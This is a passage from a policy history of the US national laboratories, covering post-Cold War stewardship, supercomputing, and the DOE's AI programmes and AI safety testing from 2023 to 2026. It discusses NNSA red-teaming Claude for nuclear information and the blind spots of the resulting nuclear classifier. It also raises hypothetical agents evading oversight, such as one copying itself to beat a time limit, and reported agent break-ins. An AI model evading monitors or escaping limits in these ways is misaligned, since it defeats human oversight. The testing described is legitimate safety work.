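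Stewardship alone did not provide enough work for the laboratories, and many managers looked to industry. By September 1993, the laboratories were "scrambling to redefine themselves", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Labs Seeking Defense Conversion Work Face Hurdles*. They mainly used cooperative research and development agreements, under which a laboratory and a company share the work and cost of a project. The three weapons laboratories soon had more than 100 such agreements with makers of cars, aircraft, textiles and other goods, according to The Scientist's *In Hot Pursuit Of Post-Cold War Survival, Weapons Labs Seek Industrial Partnerships*.

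The boom was short. The chairman of a U.S. House hearing said the department's technology-transfer funding had dropped from $264 million to $115 million in two years. The number of new agreements fell by half between 1995 and 1998, according to *Senate Report 107-30*. GAO's *Technology Transfer* reports that NNSA later signed fewer shared-cost agreements and more that the partner paid for in full. Some companies therefore valued the laboratories' help enough to buy it, but the subsidy had probably attracted many of the others.

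Work for other federal agencies was older and steadier. In the early 1990s it brought the department's laboratories about $1 billion a year, mostly from the Defense Department. Nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, grew faster. In 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited their Russian counterparts, and the two countries' weapons scientists later worked together to secure Russian plutonium and uranium. Weapons designers were well suited to this work because they knew from building bombs which materials to guard and which signs of a secret programme to look for. Nonproliferation became a permanent part of the budget, and NNSA requested $2.3 billion for it in fiscal year 2026.

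### The Galvin panel and the laboratories' reply

The Galvin panel spent ten months studying the weapons laboratories and seven others. It called it "ironic" that they were looking so hard for new missions when important work remained in their old missions of national security, energy, the environment and basic science. It thought their combined budget was larger than this work required and that they could not realistically keep their size by claiming new missions. The laboratories had also written mission statements so broad that nobody could tell one from another. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1995) likewise found that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions.

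The panel was especially doubtful about the laboratories' work with industry. It sorted possible projects by how soon they would produce results and whether they belonged to the laboratories' traditional fields. It thought the laboratories were most likely to help with long-term research inside those fields and least likely to help with near-term products outside them, because product development depends on constant contact with customers. The panel also saw a conflict over control, because a company has to steer a project to use the result, but the government has to decide how a public laboratory spends public money.

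The Galvin panel also blamed the department and Congress. GAO had counted as many as 400 oversight reviews a year at some laboratories, and the panel wanted an independent nonprofit corporation to run them with much less federal direction. The panel did not propose ending outside safety inspection. An April 1995 Department of Energy statement lists it among those who thought the department should stop regulating itself.

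None of the ten laboratory directors at a House hearing in March 1995 endorsed the corporation, though all found merit in other parts of the report, according to FYI's *Congressional Reaction to Galvin Task Force Report* (1995). The panel had also proposed moving Livermore's weapons work to the other weapons laboratories, and its nuclear materials work to Los Alamos within five years. Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, replied that he expected his laboratory's future to "turn out differently".

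The fullest reply came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose director told Congress that its nuclear weapons role had "changed but not diminished". He welcomed the panel's criticism of excessive oversight. But he also defended civilian research with universities and companies as crucial to the weapons mission, because it made first-rate scientists want to work at the laboratory. The argument is plausible, and the panel itself ranked recruiting and keeping skilled people as the first task of stewardship, ahead of simulation. But the argument could justify a very wide range of research, since almost any interesting science could attract good people. Figures on how many scientists arrive through open research and later move to weapons work could support it, but the director's statement gave none.

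On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a complete ban on nuclear tests. He said he could do so because the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and the directors of the weapons laboratories had assured him that they could maintain the stockpile (Clinton 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). On 25 September he signed a directive that kept all three weapons laboratories. O'Leary had at first favoured the plan for Livermore but now said it would save less than $50 million a year. She called the three laboratories "the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing", according to the American Institute of Physics' *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*. The administration was asking for about $4 billion for stewardship in fiscal year 1996.

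The directors had given a technical judgment on which their own laboratories' budgets depended. The country has not held a nuclear test since, which suggests the judgment was sound but does not show that the job required three laboratories of that size. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, wanted the government to base Livermore's size on the civilian projects it could win in competition. Galvin took the decision calmly and called it "a judgment call".

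### Why simulation needed the fastest computers

One of Livermore's new projects under the directive was the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which was to simulate nuclear explosions in enough detail to replace some of the evidence from tests. Older codes could often treat a weapon as symmetrical and calculate a two-dimensional slice of it. Designers then adjusted the code until it matched test results. An ageing weapon may have a crack or a gap on only one side, so it has to be simulated in three dimensions.

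A simulation divides the weapon into small cells and calculates what happens in each over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells creates eight times as many, and the time steps usually have to be half as long too. The computer therefore has to do about 16 times as much work to double the resolution.

The department became one of the most important buyers of supercomputers and paid manufacturers to develop machines they might not otherwise have built. In 1997 Sandia's ASCI Red was the first to pass a trillion calculations a second on the standard benchmark. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed a thousand trillion in 2008, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge, reached a million trillion, or exascale, in 2022. Speed had increased a millionfold in 25 years. By the rule above, doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional simulation takes 16 times the computation, so a millionfold increase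 allows about five doublings, which makes the simulation only about 32 times finer.

Surety work gained from these machines too. Sandia used them to calculate how a fuel fire heats a weapon's strong links and weak links.

The anthropologist Joseph Masco, who studied Los Alamos, was uneasy about the shift to simulation. In *The Nuclear Borderlands* (2006) he describes how each stage, from open-air tests to underground tests to computers, took scientists further from the physical experience of a nuclear explosion. A simulation also gives less independent evidence than a test because it can share the errors of the theory behind it. A designer who has never seen a prediction fail may find it harder to know when to distrust a simulation.

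### From exascale machines to an AI programme

The need to limit electricity use led the laboratories to hardware that also suited AI. The department wanted an exascale machine to run on about 20 megawatts, which was not possible with ordinary processors. Designers moved most of the arithmetic to graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once and use less energy for each. Graphics processors are also very good at multiplying big tables of numbers, which is largely what training an AI model involves. Summit, which Oak Ridge opened in 2018, had more than 27,000 of them, with special circuits for AI. The department had bought machines for simulation that were also among the best in the world for training AI models.

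Simulation gave scientists an immediate use for AI as well. They can run a slow simulation several thousand times and train a model to predict its results. This "surrogate" makes each prediction in a fraction of a second, so a designer can search a huge number of options and run the full simulation on the best few. A surrogate reproduces any error in the simulation it was trained on, and it is least reliable in unusual conditions that its training data barely covered. A surety engineer would therefore be unwise to rely on one to predict a one-in-a-million accident.

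In 2019 Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley held four public meetings on AI for science, which drew more than 1,000 scientists and engineers. Rick Stevens of Argonne and colleagues summarised them in *AI for Science* (2020), which covered the department's research fields one by one. A second report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), followed more workshops in 2022 and was organised by uses of AI, such as surrogate models, automated experiments and the control of power grids. Its title added security, and three of its six lead authors came from the weapons laboratories.

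These reports led to Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which the department announced in May 2024. Its main product would be foundation models (large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks) trained on scientific data. FYI's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) reports that David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, compared the idea to a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". According to Lockwood (2024), a supercomputing specialist, FASST's planners also listed safe and trustworthy AI as one of its four parts. The department was also starting to test AI models for nuclear danger.

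Stevens, one of the plan's architects, gave the department's computing advisers a rough estimate of its size. He described 11 possible foundation models, each needing around 100 people to build and evaluate. The initiative would take about 2,000 more staff and might "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, so the department would probably have to build more. Staff would also have to reorganise decades of scientific data before anyone could train a model on it. He expected about 200,000 researchers to use the results each day.

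Congress provided very little of the money. For fiscal year 2025 the department requested $455 million for AI projects, 53% more than it had spent in 2023, which implies about $297 million that year. The Department of Energy AI Act would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to Utility Dive. Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, pointed out that FASST could not go ahead as planned without funding from Congress. Lockwood noted that FASST was still unfunded in November 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

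The law that funded the government for the rest of fiscal year 2025 generally kept spending at the 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*. But in July 2025 Congress provided $150 million for a related "American science cloud" (Almeida, 2026, *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push*). That is about 6% of what the AI bill would have authorised for one year.

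### Whether AI is a new reason to exist

A sceptic could see FASST as more of the search for new missions that the Galvin panel had criticised. Stevens told the advisers that the department had everything it needed for progress in AI except, until recently, a mandate. He justified the programme partly by competition with China and Russia, much as an earlier generation had justified the weapons laboratories by competition with the Soviet Union. The plan also came as the department was finishing its exascale project and its computing staff needed new work.

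Peter Westwick's *The National Labs* (2003), a history covering 1947 to 1974, gives some support to this reading. It shows laboratories competing with one another and moving into new fields as their first tasks matured. Research on radiation injuries, for instance, grew into broad programmes in biology and medicine. But if such diversification has been normal for the laboratories since the 1940s, their expansion into AI is weak evidence that they had run out of other reasons to exist.

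The budgets are evidence against the sceptic's view, at least for the weapons laboratories. In fiscal year 2023 the department's AI spending equalled about 1.7% of NNSA's $17.1 billion weapons account. Its $455 million AI request for 2025 equalled 2.4% of the $19.3 billion Congress provided for weapons that year.

These percentages understate the scale of AI, because the weapons account also pays for factories and guards, and other budgets may fund some AI work. A fairer comparison is with the account's funding for weapons research, technology and engineering, which was $3.2 billion in 2025. The AI request was about 14% of that. The full $2.4 billion a year, which Congress did not provide, would have been 75%, enough to change what the laboratories mainly do.

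The weapons laboratories also had little need of AI to justify themselves, because they already had plenty of work. In 2024 NNSA was running seven warhead modernisation programmes, and its head, Jill Hruby, said the agency had more to do than at any time since the Manhattan Project. The sceptic's argument fits Argonne better, since it has no warheads to maintain and its head of computing, Stevens, was the one asking for thousands of staff.

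Supporters of the laboratories can argue that AI simply continues the existing mission, because it runs on computers the department had already bought for simulation and can speed up calculations that stewardship and energy research already require. insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* similarly traces the later Genesis Mission to a 2020 plan to link the department's computing facilities. This argument is persuasive for surrogates and for models trained on the laboratories' own data. It is less persuasive for a pledge to build "the world's most powerful" scientific AI systems, which goes well beyond speeding up existing programmes.

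The Galvin panel accepted that laboratories could apply their skills, including high-performance computing, to new problems, but not where companies or universities were already doing the work well. In 2024 Stevens argued that FASST met this condition because AI companies were interested in science but could not afford to do the heavy work themselves. When the Genesis Mission began in November 2025, the department listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among its collaborators.

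## Testing AI models for nuclear and biological danger, 2023–2026

While the Energy Department was planning its own AI models, it also took on testing other developers' models. In October 2023, President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023). It gave the Energy Secretary 270 days to plan evaluation tools and "testbeds", which are controlled computing environments where staff can try out a model. At a minimum, the tools had to detect output that could create nuclear, proliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy security threats. The Secretary could do this work only to guard against those threats, and also had to develop guardrails for the models.

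No law required companies to hand over their models, so the testing that followed depended on companies that volunteered.

### How two departments divided the work

The other main tester was the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the summer of 2024, the Commerce and Energy departments agreed to a memorandum on AI safety research and testing. In it, the Department of Energy (2024) listed what it could contribute, including four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers and the ability to test models for national security threats.

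Biden divided most of the testing work between agencies in a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", meaning a model's capacity to act on its own. The Energy Department would lead testing for nuclear danger. NNSA had 120 days to start building a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified information where necessary.

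A month later the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST, the institute chaired it, and the first members included the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. The Energy Department said the ten included Argonne, Pacific Northwest, Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge. The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

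President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which ended the Energy Secretary's duty to build the testing tools. Testing continued, and the revocation did not by itself cancel the 2024 memorandum, the taskforce or the agreements with companies. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He asked it for unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

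Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. The new agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow testing in classified environments and let TRAINS evaluators take part. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, so five companies were giving CAISI early access, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

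The laboratories therefore kept a place in federal testing after the order was no longer in force, but it is much less clear how much of the work they do. The figure of 40 covers everything CAISI has evaluated, so it is not a count of laboratory tests.

### Why nuclear questions need the laboratories

A company can hire biologists to judge whether its model's answers could help someone make a pathogen, since much of what they need to know is in published journals. It can't do the same for nuclear weapons, because American law treats information about designing and making them as secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Most of the people who know which answers are right work, or used to work, for NNSA and its laboratories.

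Suppose a model describes a way to arrange explosives around a plutonium pit. A tester without a clearance can compare the answer with public sources, but some of those are wrong, and the tester cannot tell whether the design would work. A weapons designer at Livermore could, but the designer's verdict is itself sensitive, because a company that submitted 100 versions and learned which one was correct would have learned something about building a bomb. Even a list of the questions worth asking could help someone trying to build one.

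That is why Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked NNSA for help in April 2024. For about a year, NNSA staff "red teamed" Claude in a secure environment, posing as hostile users and trying to get dangerous information out of it. This was closer to the laboratories' nonproliferation work than to surety.

Classification also makes the results hard to check. Anthropic does not publish what NNSA found, so outside researchers cannot tell how many questions the testers asked, how hard they tried to get answers or how often Claude gave a useful one. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a project of the AI companies' industry body, similarly releases material only after expert review. These restrictions are reasonable, because a detailed report on where a model gave useful answers would show others how to get them.

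But secrecy also hides weak testing, because readers who see only the announcement cannot tell whether a year of red teaming was thorough. A second cleared team could judge that without publishing anything sensitive. The weapons laboratories already review one another's warhead assessments, and they could do the same for AI models, with one laboratory designing the tests and another looking for what the tests missed. NNSA could then at least publish whether the two laboratories agreed.

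### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and potentially dangerous ones. Anthropic says the two sides built it without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations.

NNSA first listed indicators that separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. They turned the list into a classifier, tested it on artificial prompts, and sent the results to NNSA, which checked each label. Then they adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

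The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These three figures together imply the make-up of the test. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so 3.8% of all prompts must equal 5.2% of the harmful ones:

3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. If there were 300, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 benign. A perfect score on 80 benign prompts is encouraging, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

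Hardly any real users are trying to build a bomb, unlike in that test set. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations on nuclear subjects is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 real attempts but also flag about 1,000 innocent conversations, so only about one flagged conversation in 12 would be dangerous. Polygraph screening for spies fails for the same reason, but a false alarm does far less harm here because it can simply lead to a second look.

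The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Anthropic's staff cleared these cases with another tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged some of the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Their messages are therefore a better test than the artificial prompts, though professional testers may still phrase things more openly than a careful proliferator would.

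The missed cases are more worrying than the false alarms. Anthropic did not say whether the final percentages came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier. Reusing prompts would inflate the score. The indicators NNSA shared may also miss questions that are dangerous because of facts that are still classified, and Anthropic would have no way to notice. NNSA could measure that gap privately with its own prompts.

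Even so, a classifier that catches most careless attempts is useful, and a company could not have built one as good on its own. Anthropic offered the method to its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum.

### The biology experiment at Los Alamos

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced an experiment with Los Alamos to find out how much a model helps people at the laboratory bench. OpenAI's earlier biological tests had used written questions, but a person may know that a step requires a mass spectrometer, or be able to describe the procedure, without being able to carry it out on a real sample.

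The plan was for experts and novices to do standard tasks such as putting foreign genetic material into a cell, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. These tasks were safe stand-ins for more dangerous work. Participants would be able to talk to GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and show it their equipment through a camera. The researchers would measure "uplift", or how much more often and more accurately people completed the tasks with the model's help.

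A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) briefly described how people without expertise learned, with AI guidance, to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and then to purify it. The researchers concluded that AI can improve novices' skills for both beneficial and potentially malicious experiments. OpenAI supplied the models, while Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its internal research fund. The internal funding is a point in favour of the study's independence, because it gave the laboratory less reason to please OpenAI.

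The account doesn't give the number of participants or the success rate, and it doesn't mention a comparison group or the experts in the original plan. Without a comparison, nobody can work out the uplift. An 80% success rate with the model would mean a large uplift if only 10% of novices could succeed with a textbook and an internet search, but a small one if 70% could, and the published conclusion is consistent with both.

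The missing numbers are harder to justify here than in the nuclear work. Making insulin in bacteria has been an industrial process since the 1980s, so a success rate would reveal very little. Full results could also have helped other laboratories repeat the experiment on later models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so a study of it is now weak evidence of what the best models can help a novice do.

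### What the laboratories' AI safety groups do

The Los Alamos study was part of the work of a new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group, which the laboratory set up to examine such dangers. Other laboratories use "AI safety" or "AI security" to mean rather different work.

Oak Ridge opened its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023, before Biden's order. Much of its research concerns attacks on AI systems, such as altering an image so that a model misidentifies it. Livermore's most visible project, the Mjölnir testbed, also concerns such attacks. The laboratory and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office launched it in April 2026 for power companies and their suppliers. Users upload a model, the testbed attacks it, and the results show how easily someone could manipulate the model or extract confidential data from it. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate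 models for energy operations* reports that users can compare models directly, which would help a grid operator choosing between two products.

Pacific Northwest has tied its work more closely to weapons and federal testing. *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2024) announced that the lab would help the taskforce, known as TRAINS, examine models for security risks.

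Oak Ridge and Livermore work mainly on protecting models from attackers, whereas the NNSA and Los Alamos tests are meant to reduce the danger from what a model could teach its users. A laboratory that is very good at securing models may have little experience of testing for dangerous knowledge.

### Misuse and loss of control

Neither kind of work deals directly with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it. Biden's 2023 order recognised the danger in its definition of the most powerful models, which included those that could evade human oversight through deception. But the threats it assigned to the Energy Department mainly concerned harmful output, and the 2024 memorandum gave the testing of autonomy to the Commerce Department. Lutnick's 2025 instructions to CAISI listed cyberattacks and biological and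 chemical weapons as examples, but not autonomy.

The tests reflect those instructions. NNSA tested what a hostile user could get from Claude, and Los Alamos tested what a novice could do with GPT-4o. Neither test would catch an agent that, while running a simulation, copied itself to another computer to get around a time limit. Nobody would have asked it for anything dangerous, no novice would have gained any skill, and the nuclear classifier would have nothing to flag because the agent had not mentioned plutonium. To catch the problem, a tester would have to give the agent a realistic task and review everything it did.

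The closest public laboratory project seems to be Mjölnir, which can show whether a model behaves unsafely. But it does this mostly by attacking the model, and an agent may misbehave even when nobody is attacking it.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake in the process, which a tester who checks only the booking would miss.

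It is not obvious that the weapons laboratories should lead on this. Their advantage in nuclear testing comes from knowledge that nobody else is allowed to hold, and they have no equivalent secret knowledge of how AI systems misbehave. The companies know far more about their own models, and specialist evaluators have spent longer studying agents. The laboratories can offer isolated computers and staff with clearances and a habit of asking how a system fails. They also have a direct interest in how agents fail, because they are beginning to let them operate expensive and sometimes hazardous equipment.

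### A bill to put the Energy Department in charge

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* to make the Department of Energy responsible for testing AI models for both nuclear and biological danger. The Energy Secretary would have had 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme, and every developer whose model met the threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training would have had to take part.

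Developers would have had to comply before bringing a model to market, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for violations at no less than $1 million a day. The programme would have gathered evidence on hostile users and on AI systems "going rogue", according to CircleID's *U.S. Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*. Hawley also wanted it to track threats to civil liberties and workers, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

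There is a reasonable case for choosing the Energy Department because it has the computers and cleared staff, and it can test a model against classified information, which most agencies cannot. The case is much weaker for civil liberties and jobs, because physicists at Livermore have no special expertise in them.

The bill would also have given the Energy Department a conflict of interest, much like the one that had led Congress to create the Safety Board. The department would have decided whether its partners could sell their products. It was already using company models in its laboratories when the senators introduced the bill, and two months later it launched the Genesis Mission with several of the same companies as collaborators. An independent office inside the department might have eased the conflict, but the department's history with the Board suggests that outside inspectors would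 have been safer.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and in mid-2026 LegisLetter still listed that as the latest action. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The department's other proposed legal mandate to evaluate AI risks, in the 2024 Department of Energy AI Act, had already failed.

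### Federal AI policy in late 2026

The administration instead chose voluntary tests and gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed in June, set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It names the Treasury and the departments of War, Homeland Security and Commerce, but not the Energy Department, whose laboratories could take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies.

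The autumn measures gave the laboratories no clearer role. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in which they agreed to work with "independent auditors". On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary. None is from the Energy Department. According to *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026), the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the government should do about them. It could therefore still recommend a role for the laboratories.

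CAISI, their main link to civilian testing, has meanwhile weakened. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* described an office that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its managers had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought being closer to the President might bring the centre more money.

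CAISSI has also worked with a company on a test that a laboratory might have built. Scale AI developed DualChem with the centre under a cooperative research and development agreement and released it in October 2026. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about two-thirds. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and several of the laboratories in TRAINS employ chemists who work on weapons threats. But choosing Scale was defensible, because it specialises in building such tests and most of the chemistry involved needs no clearance.

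In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). CAISSI was not one of the two centres, but its parent institute, like the laboratories, now helps speed up the use of AI as well as test it.

An October proposal would bring in independent reviewers for the new classified tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. She would give the checking to federally funded research centers, because they have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. Sixteen of the Energy Department's laboratories are such centers, but the four she suggests already work for the Defense Department,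 and include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The weapons laboratories could also claim independence, but they would have to explain their growing partnerships with the companies whose models they would be checking.

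## AI company partnerships with the laboratories, 2024–2026

The companies whose AI models the laboratories test for danger also supply the laboratories with models, chips and computing, and the two relationships grew together. In November 2024, while NNSA was testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear knowledge, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described AI developers as racing for government contracts. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced a partnership with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

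### The main agreements

| Agreement | What the companies gave | What they received | Who paid | What they or the government published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: OpenAI models for Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer | Reasoning models | Users at all three weapons laboratories | No public price | Announcements and planned uses |
| February 2025: the "AI Jam" | Access to frontier models | Scientists' feedback on the answers | No public price | Numbers of scientists and laboratories |
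| July 2025: Claude at Livermore | Access for about 10,000 staff | A prominent customer | No public price | A list of uses |
| July 2025: AWS at Idaho | Cloud computing and AI agents for reactor design | A prominent customer | No public price | A description of a prototype |
| October 2025: AMD, Nvidia and Oracle machines | Chips, systems and capital | A share of the computing power | Companies and government | Plans for the machines |
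| December 2025: 24 Genesis memorandums | Willingness to collaborate | A route to later agreements | No payment announced | The list of names |
| January 2026: AWS pilot for NNSA | A trial of AI in a classified cloud | $10 million | NNSA's weapons account | Spending records |
| June 2026: AWS classified cloud | Computing for secret weapons data | A role across the weapons complex | No public price | The authorisation and planned uses |
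| July 2026: Genesis consortium commitments | More than $800 million in services and money | A part in the mission | Consortium members | One combined total |

At the AI Jam, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried the models on problems from their own fields. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), the scientists judged the responses and gave structured feedback to guide the development of later systems. Anthropic provided Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had launched that week. The companies had their models checked by specialists who could spot subtle errors, and the scientists got an early look at what the models could do. Neither company stated in its account of the event how often the models were right.

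Livermore ran a pilot, took part in the AI Jam and held an event in March 2025 at which about 3,200 staff tried Claude. In July it extended access to the whole laboratory. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* lists uses including fusion research, computer code and the analysis of data on airborne radioactive releases. It ends by inviting other organisations to contact the company's public sector team.

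It is hard to find out what the government pays for such access. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) found only one contract with Anthropic on the government's public spending website, an $18,960 award from the State Department. Livermore's purchase may be missing because the contractor that runs the laboratory can buy software itself. Anthropic and other companies also offered their services to federal agencies for $1 a year. Agencies can still end up paying a lot if staff build their work around a product before anyone has compared it with the alternatives.

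In October 2025 the Department of Energy changed how it pays for supercomputers when it announced two machines for Oak Ridge with AMD chips, Lux and Discovery, and two for Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle, Solstice and Equinox. The department had generally bought its big machines, but under the new model companies put up capital and share the computing power with the laboratories. The department expects Lux and Discovery to support its American Science Cloud. A laboratory that shares a machine with its supplier gets it sooner and at lower cost, but it needs a clear rule for who has priority when both want to use it.

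The 24 agreements of 18 December 2025 required much less of their signatories. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) names five developers of large AI models (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), five chip makers (AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia) and six sellers of servers or cloud computing (AWS, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Oracle). The other eight were Accenture, Armada, DrivenData, Palantir, Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI and XPRIZE. All 24 had answered a request for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories.

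These agreements were memorandums of understanding. OpenAI's set up a way to share information and left projects to later agreements, and Oracle's was explicitly non-binding. The Department of Energy attached one useful condition, that anything produced for the Genesis Mission be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one maker's technology. Power Magazine's *DOE's 'Genesis Mission' Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* interprets this as an attempt to avoid being tied to a single supplier.

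By July 2026 the mission's consortium had 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies as members, alongside the 17 laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) put their commitments at more than $800 million, over five times what Congress had provided for the science cloud a year earlier. But that total includes computing credits, model access and staff expertise as well as cash. Cloud credits usually cost the provider less than their face value, and a laboratory can spend them only with that provider.

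### Venado, from open science to weapons work

Los Alamos opened the Venado supercomputer in April 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine a CPU with a GPU and 920 that have only CPUs. NNSA (2025) lists materials design, DNA and the treatment of disease, and power grid resilience among the subjects of research in Venado's first year.

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It would also move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) adds that Microsoft would help deploy the models, and that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the new Trump administration.

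Mark Chadwick, who oversees computing at Los Alamos, said the laboratory had always planned the move but made it quickly because AI was advancing so fast (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, 2025). Bob Webster, the laboratory's weapons director, gave a blunter reason at a conference in January 2026, saying the laboratory wanted to ask AI tools questions that nobody should ask on an open network, "because it might actually get the answer right" (Wilden, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*).

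NNSA had tested Claude in a secure environment for the same reason. Webster did not say how often the models are right, and running them on a secure network keeps their answers secret but does not verify them. Los Alamos could measure the models' accuracy privately by asking them questions its designers have already answered.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its classified machine Venado was running OpenAI's o3 in August 2025. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, to ordinary customers earlier that month.

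NNSA plans to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other subjects. The plutonium research could affect judgments about warheads, so the digital assurance rules for nuclear weapons surety may apply to it.

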